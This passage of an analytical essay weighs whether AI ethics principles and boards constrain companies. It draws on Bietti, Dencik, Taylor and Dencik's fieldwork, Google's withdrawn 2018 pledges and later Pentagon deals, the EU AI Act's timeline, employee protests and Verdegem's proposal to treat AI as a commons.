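Although none of these critics claims that morality is an illusion, some write as though ethics consisted of what companies do in its name. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, Bietti (2020) regards that as a mistake. She accepts that ethics washing is on the rise, but thinks that scholars and policymakers have reacted with "ethics bashing", in which they reduce moral philosophy to ethics boards and codes and then dismiss it along with them. They treat philosophy as a cover for bad conduct, a rival to political organising, or an ivory-tower distraction.

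The suspicion persists in Biopolitical Philosophy's blog post *From Bioethics to AI Ethics* (2026), which calls AI ethics the new favourite philosophy of billionaires and says that companies typically hire ethicists to rubber-stamp their latest projects. Bietti concedes much of this when she says that philosophers in companies find their skills subordinated to commercial goals. But the post also condemns the companies on moral grounds, which is hard to reconcile with the view that ethics as such is worthless.

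Bietti published a longer version in *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), a special journal issue that Green edited. It uses surveillance to show what moral philosophy is for. Some people object to surveillance because those who know they are being watched censor themselves and develop less freely. Others object to the harm it does, such as discrimination, and still others object that it fails to treat people with equal respect. These reasons support different policies. Someone worried about self-development might accept data collection that opened good jobs to everyone equally. Someone worried about harm would want safeguards against discriminatory results, and someone worried about respect might ban nearly all surveillance. A critic who says only that surveillance is about power has not yet chosen among these positions.

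Companies' misuse of ethics does not show that ethics cannot address power. By the same reasoning, people would have to give up on law, which companies also try to shape, and on data justice, which Dencik wants to rescue because others have captured it. The inference needs another premise, that something in ethics itself keeps people from examining power. The best candidate is Van Maanen's claim that ethics is about what an individual should do. That is true of most codes for engineers, but not of moral philosophy in general. The socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen, from whom Dencik takes the idea of rescuing justice, was concerned with equality in all social relations. Ratti points to Rosalie Waelen, who in 2022 recast the usual issues of AI ethics as questions of power and emancipation. In 2025, the philosopher Rainer Mühlhoff made power the subject of an ethics of AI.

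Lily Hu's contribution to the special issue supports a more careful version of the suspicion. She compares technology ethics with the history of human rights in the twentieth century, which she thinks gives people reason to distrust moral language that avoids political battles. But she thinks that history also shows how an old ideal can become a new demand on people who had been exempted from moral standards. People can use moral language to avoid a political fight or to start one, depending on what they ask for.

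Defenders of ethics can also reply that Andrejevic's own critique relies on moral judgment. Bietti maintains that nobody can judge technology from a neutral position "outside morality". Andrejevic's charge that the online economy exploits its users assumes that exploitation is wrong, and someone who saw nothing wrong with it could accept all his facts and not object. Appealing to the socialist tradition doesn't remove this assumption, because there too, as Dencik explains, exploitation broadly means that one group can take *unfair* advantage of another.

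His best answer is to admit that his objection is a moral one, but add that moral argument doesn't settle who decides. People will go on disagreeing about ownership even after hearing all the reasons. Van Maanen takes the same view of political conflict, and sees some value in leaving such differences unresolved. The vendor of a hiring filter, the employers who buy it and the applicants may each hold a respectable moral view of it. At present the vendor and the employers can act on theirs. A vote, a strike or a lawsuit could give force to the applicants' view even if nobody has won the philosophical argument. On this account, ethics frameworks fall short because they have no authority over owners, whatever subjects they cover.

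This answer is persuasive, but it is a weaker claim than "futile", and it raises moral questions again, because somebody has to justify giving the applicants a say.

 

Bietti also warns that when critics treat every dispute as a clash of power, people in different social positions find it harder to talk to each other. She admits that they aren't all equally able to be heard, and says that anyone who sets up a space for ethical debate should deal with that inequality first. Andrejevic could accept this condition, which few company ethics boards would meet.

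### What the disagreement turns on

Critics and defenders disagree about whether ethics displaces regulation or prepares the way for it. Munn cites Paul Nemitz, who thinks the attention to ethics lets companies carry on while legislation is delayed, although Nemitz also wants laws to follow the ethics swiftly. Ratti thinks ethicists give regulators a sense of direction. Dencik's account suggests that ethics may prepare the way for regulation but make it just as narrow. A law might then require plenty of bias checks and leave the business model alone. Passing a law would therefore not be enough to vindicate ethics. It would also matter whether the law restricted what companies may do with a system, and whether ethicists had asked for those restrictions or had only made milder ones respectable.

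Another question is whether ethics can address ownership. Moral philosophers can discuss it, so the doubt is about what they do in practice. Ratti describes a health-risk algorithm that wrongly rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients. Its designers had used spending on care as a measure of need, and people with poor access to care spend less. His analysis connects the biased score to unequal access to medicine, which goes well beyond a technical fix. He doesn't ask who owned the algorithm or who chose to use it, though his method would allow him to. Defenders of ethics would have a stronger case if they could point to an ethics body that had made an owner give up some control.

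It is also uncertain whether civic institutions can do better. Legislators and unions have already turned demands for justice into risk categories and data rights, so they are open to the same kind of capture as ethics boards. Works councils have an advantage because they give employees a say in decisions. But job applicants are scattered across a city, rarely know one another and stop being applicants once they find work. Neither Dencik nor Andrejevic describes a body that could represent them.

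## What ethics principles and public action have achieved

A committee that once oversaw DeepMind Health, a medical subsidiary of Google, came closest to being an ethics body that could make an owner give up control. Taylor and Dencik's (2020) *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics* describes it as freer than most. Its members signed no confidentiality agreements and could hire outside researchers, and its chair, Julian Huppert, saw the job as holding the company to account. When Google absorbed the business in 2018, the committee publicly questioned whether DeepMind Health could still keep Google's parent company from using its health data for profit. The committee did not prevent the change of control, and by the end of the year it no longer existed.

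### Inside the companies

Taylor and Dencik based their study on fieldwork from 2014 to 2019. They observed and interviewed people at technology firms, including mobile network operators and data consultancies, and attended meetings on data ethics. They ended the fieldwork with eight or nine interviews in Europe (they give both numbers), mostly with campaigners and with people who ran or sat on corporate ethics programmes.

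They found that bigger firms tend to treat ethics as insurance against public alarm, while others see it as a form of corporate social responsibility. Ethics can also reassure a firm's own staff. Palantir, an American data company, has drawn criticism for its work with police and immigration authorities. Courtney Bowman, who helps run its privacy and civil liberties team, told the researchers that the ethics process attracts recruits who would otherwise refuse to work there. Asked whether the team or the company's outside advisers could veto a project, Bowman replied, "I wouldn't characterise it as an explicit veto." Facebook's ethics review of 2016–17 excluded the company's labour practices, although employees were uneasy about the low-paid workers who screen violent and sexual content.

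This is good evidence for Andrejevic's claim that ethics frameworks sidestep control, especially since Bowman had no obvious reason to play down the team's powers. But Taylor and Dencik did not compare these firms with similar ones that had no ethics process. They can't tell whether Palantir would have taken on worse work without its team, and outsiders would have trouble finding projects that ethics staff quietly stopped.

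Ruster's *Responsible AI Practices* reviews research on why such efforts so often achieve little. The problem predates AI. A study of the thousand largest American companies of 1994 found that most had adopted ethics policies or codes, but implementation varied so much that the codes were largely symbolic.

Ruster identifies four barriers. Developers think of their tools as neutral, and they lack the power to act on their concerns. Each builds only one component, so nobody feels responsible for the whole, and their organisation's culture may not value responsibility. On the lack of power, she cites a study in which software engineers could spot a wide range of ethical problems without a checklist, but many did nothing because they feared for their income, future jobs or visas. This is hard to reconcile with the diagnosis after the 2018 scandals that engineers needed more training in ethics.

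She then compares the barriers with the available remedies, using a framework that ranges from adjusting an algorithm's parameters to changing a system's purpose. For a hiring filter, adjusting parameters might mean changing the passing score, while changing the purpose would mean asking whether the employer should want a cheap way to reject people at all. Technical remedies such as toolkits and audits work near the parameter end of the range, but the barriers occur throughout it.

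The mismatch comes partly from her definition of a technical remedy as one that treats responsibility as a problem with a known fix. She also cites little evidence that the broader remedies work better. One of them would at least shift some control. When a company builds AI with and for Indigenous users, the contract could include a right to terminate for "cultural misalignment", a power unlike any that Palantir's advisers had.

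### What happened to Google's pledges

Google's 2018 pledges on weapons and surveillance lasted less than seven years. Google has left the original post online, with a note dated 4 February 2025 that mentions "updates" but doesn't explain them. The revised text, *AI Principles*, has no list of uses that the company rules out.

Google's principles still call for weighing benefits against risks. In 2018, Google refused to build weapons whatever the benefits, but it can now weigh weapons projects like any others. The text still mentions international law and human rights, but as standards that oversight should "align with" rather than as grounds for refusing a project.

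Google gave its reasons in a blog post, *Responsible AI*. It said that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that countries were competing to lead in it, and that democracies and like-minded companies should work together on AI that "supports national security". It did not mention the pledges it was dropping. Google (2026) still says the principles guide its work on responsible AI.

In late April 2026, Google agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for any lawful purpose. The contract gives the company no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making", according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. It states that the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But experts told Nolan (2026,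 *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*) that this wording places no enforceable obligation on the Pentagon. One of them, the lawyer Charlie Bullock, said Google would also have to remove technical safeguards that interfered with lawful uses.

Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal* relays a Bloomberg report that Google withdrew in February 2026 from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, after an internal ethics review. If the review was the reason, ethics staff stopped a weapons project a year after Google dropped its public pledge. Such projects may be easier to stop when the product is plainly a weapon. A general-purpose model, like the one Google sold the Pentagon access to, has no single use to object to.

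Anthropic and OpenAI make a better comparison. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, refused the "all lawful purposes" terms and lost its military business. OpenAI publicly supported Anthropic's red lines but then signed a contract for "all lawful use". So a stated limit can restrain a company, contrary to Munn's view that principles are useless, but only if its managers are willing to lose business over it. That leaves the decision with managers, which is roughly Andrejevic's complaint. It is also hard to credit the 2018 pledges with Google's earlier caution about defence work, because Nolan attributes that caution to the employee revolt that prompted the pledges.

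### From guidelines to law

Thomas Metzinger, the philosopher on the EU's expert group, told the European Parliament in 2019 that industry cultivated ethical debate to delay enforceable law. Taylor and Dencik quote his remark that Facebook and Amazon like long debates because the law has to wait until the debates end. The EU nevertheless adopted a binding law, the AI Act, in 2024.

Lawmakers listed the experts' seven "non-binding" principles in *Recital 27* of the EU AI Act, and wrote in *Recital 7* that the rules for high-risk systems should take the guidelines into account. Recitals explain a law's purpose and don't impose duties. But in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023) find that the guidelines had a deeper influence on the Commission's 2021 proposal, which banned "unacceptable" risks and required that any remaining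 risk in a high-risk system be "acceptable". That idea was central to the guidelines but absent from the Commission's own 2020 white paper.

Some of Metzinger's red lines also reappeared in the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring, the untargeted scraping of images to build facial recognition databases, and live biometric identification by law enforcement in public places. The last ban is narrower than Metzinger wanted. Other remote biometric identification is classed as high-risk, so companies may sell it if they meet certain requirements.

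Many of those requirements are not yet in force. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives these dates:

| From | What applies |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | The first eight bans |
| August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models, and most of the penalties |
| August 2026 | Most other rules, with enforcement of those that apply |
| December 2026 | A ninth ban, on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent or child sexual abuse material; a transparency duty for certain older systems that generate content |
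| December 2027 | Rules for listed high-risk uses, including hiring |
| August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

The last two dates come from an amendment of July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which gives a vendor of hiring filters until December 2027 to comply with the high-risk rules. One reason for the delay was that the European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025 for the technical standards that companies could use to show compliance. By October 2026 they had published one, on quality management. Unfinished technical work helped delay the rules long after the experts had completed their guidelines, so talk of ethics is not the only thing that can hold up a law.

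The European case rules out the simple version of the displacement claim, in which a government that sponsors ethics principles no longer wants to pass laws. Metzinger's version could still be true, because nobody knows whether the EU would have passed a stricter law, or passed one sooner, without the guidelines. The EU had also just brought in its data protection law and might well have regulated AI anyway.

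Smuha writes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689* that regulators around the world have mostly issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations. Germany asked its data ethics commission to suggest legislation, while Britain gave its centre for data ethics a purely advisory role, against a parliamentary committee's recommendation. These differences suggest that what happens to ethical advice depends mainly on what a government already wants to do.

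The Act addresses structural questions more than Dencik's criticism implies, because its bans depend on what a system is for. Employers may not use emotion recognition on their workers, however accurate the software is. Andrejevic's argument about accuracy supports this sort of rule. The ban does not cover advertisers that use emotion recognition on shoppers' faces, but their systems would normally count as high-risk.

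The Act regulates AI systems by their risks and general-purpose models by their capabilities, regardless of who owns them, so one vendor's filter could still screen all of a city's job applicants. Laux and colleagues add that the 2021 proposal left developers to make most of the judgements about acceptable risk. It defined roles for a system's providers, users and distributors, but not for the people the system makes decisions about. It was also meant to promote the use of AI, so it was unlikely to address whether employers should buy filters.

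### Public pressure and public ownership

The protests at Google are a small test of whether pressure from employees works better than principles. In 2018 thousands of employees got their way, but their influence proved about as easy to remove as the pledges it had won. In 2026 nearly 600 employees, later about a thousand, signed a letter against the classified deal, and management told staff that Google "proudly" worked with the military. A former employee who had resigned over Project Maven told Nolan that layoffs had weakened workers' leverage and that Google had shut down many of the internal mailing lists they used to organise.

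OpenAI's contract drew more protest, including dissent among its staff and a customer boycott of ChatGPT. Chief executive Sam Altman apologised for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it. Bullock thought OpenAI's contract, unlike Google's, offered some guarantee against certain kinds of domestic mass surveillance, though OpenAI has published only part of the text. The boycott may have helped, but it targeted a product that people could easily give up, unlike a hiring filter.

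Public criticism has also stopped some government systems, though stopping a system is easier than running one. Campaigners defeated the Dutch welfare system in court, and Laux and colleagues mention that objectors also ended a Danish programme that profiled families to find vulnerable children.

Control by the state differs from control by citizens, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows. The Pentagon punished Anthropic for keeping to its own ethical limits. After the company refused its terms, the Pentagon ordered the military and all defence contractors to stop using Anthropic's products within six months, and labelled the company a "supply chain risk". Anthropic was challenging the label in court as of May 2026. Someone who objected only to corporate power should welcome the punishment, and there is a respectable argument for the Pentagon's position, since Americans elect their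 government but not Anthropic's managers.

The weakness in that argument is the word "lawful". Legal experts told Nolan that current law lets American authorities buy personal data from commercial brokers and analyse it with AI, which amounts to mass surveillance. A contract that allows any lawful use protects people only as well as the law does, and the people under surveillance had no part in negotiating it. Congress could change the law, which would be civic control in a fairly ordinary sense and would bind the Pentagon as well as the companies.

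Verdegem (2022), in *Dismantling AI capitalism*, goes further and proposes that society treat AI as a commons, a jointly held resource rather than private property. He argues that a few companies dominate AI because they have the data, the computing power and the specialists, so he proposes a public alternative to each. Citizens would pool data. Governments would invest in computing facilities open to universities, smaller firms and community groups, and would fund universities well enough to keep their researchers. Communities and workers would help decide which work to automate.

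Verdegem prefers common ownership to breaking the companies up, at least for social media, because a network is useful largely because everyone is on it. Much of this resembles Andrejevic's case for public media, but Verdegem is more specific about who would govern, suggesting cooperatives in which workers, users and other groups each have representatives. He doesn't estimate the cost or explain how a public computing service would keep up with companies that can spend far more. His examples of successful public investment, such as the early funding of Google's search algorithm, fit his argument poorly because private companies ended up owning the results.

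The data trust is the part of his plan closest to practice. He says several countries have tried it, but he reports no results. A trust takes control of people's data and lets companies use them only for agreed purposes. One for job seekers could hold their career records and refuse any vendor that would not let applicants appeal to a human recruiter. It would also give applicants a lasting representative, which neither Dencik nor Andrejevic provides. But a vendor could train its filter on the records that employers already keep. The trust would then have nothing to bargain with unless a law stopped employers from handing those records over.
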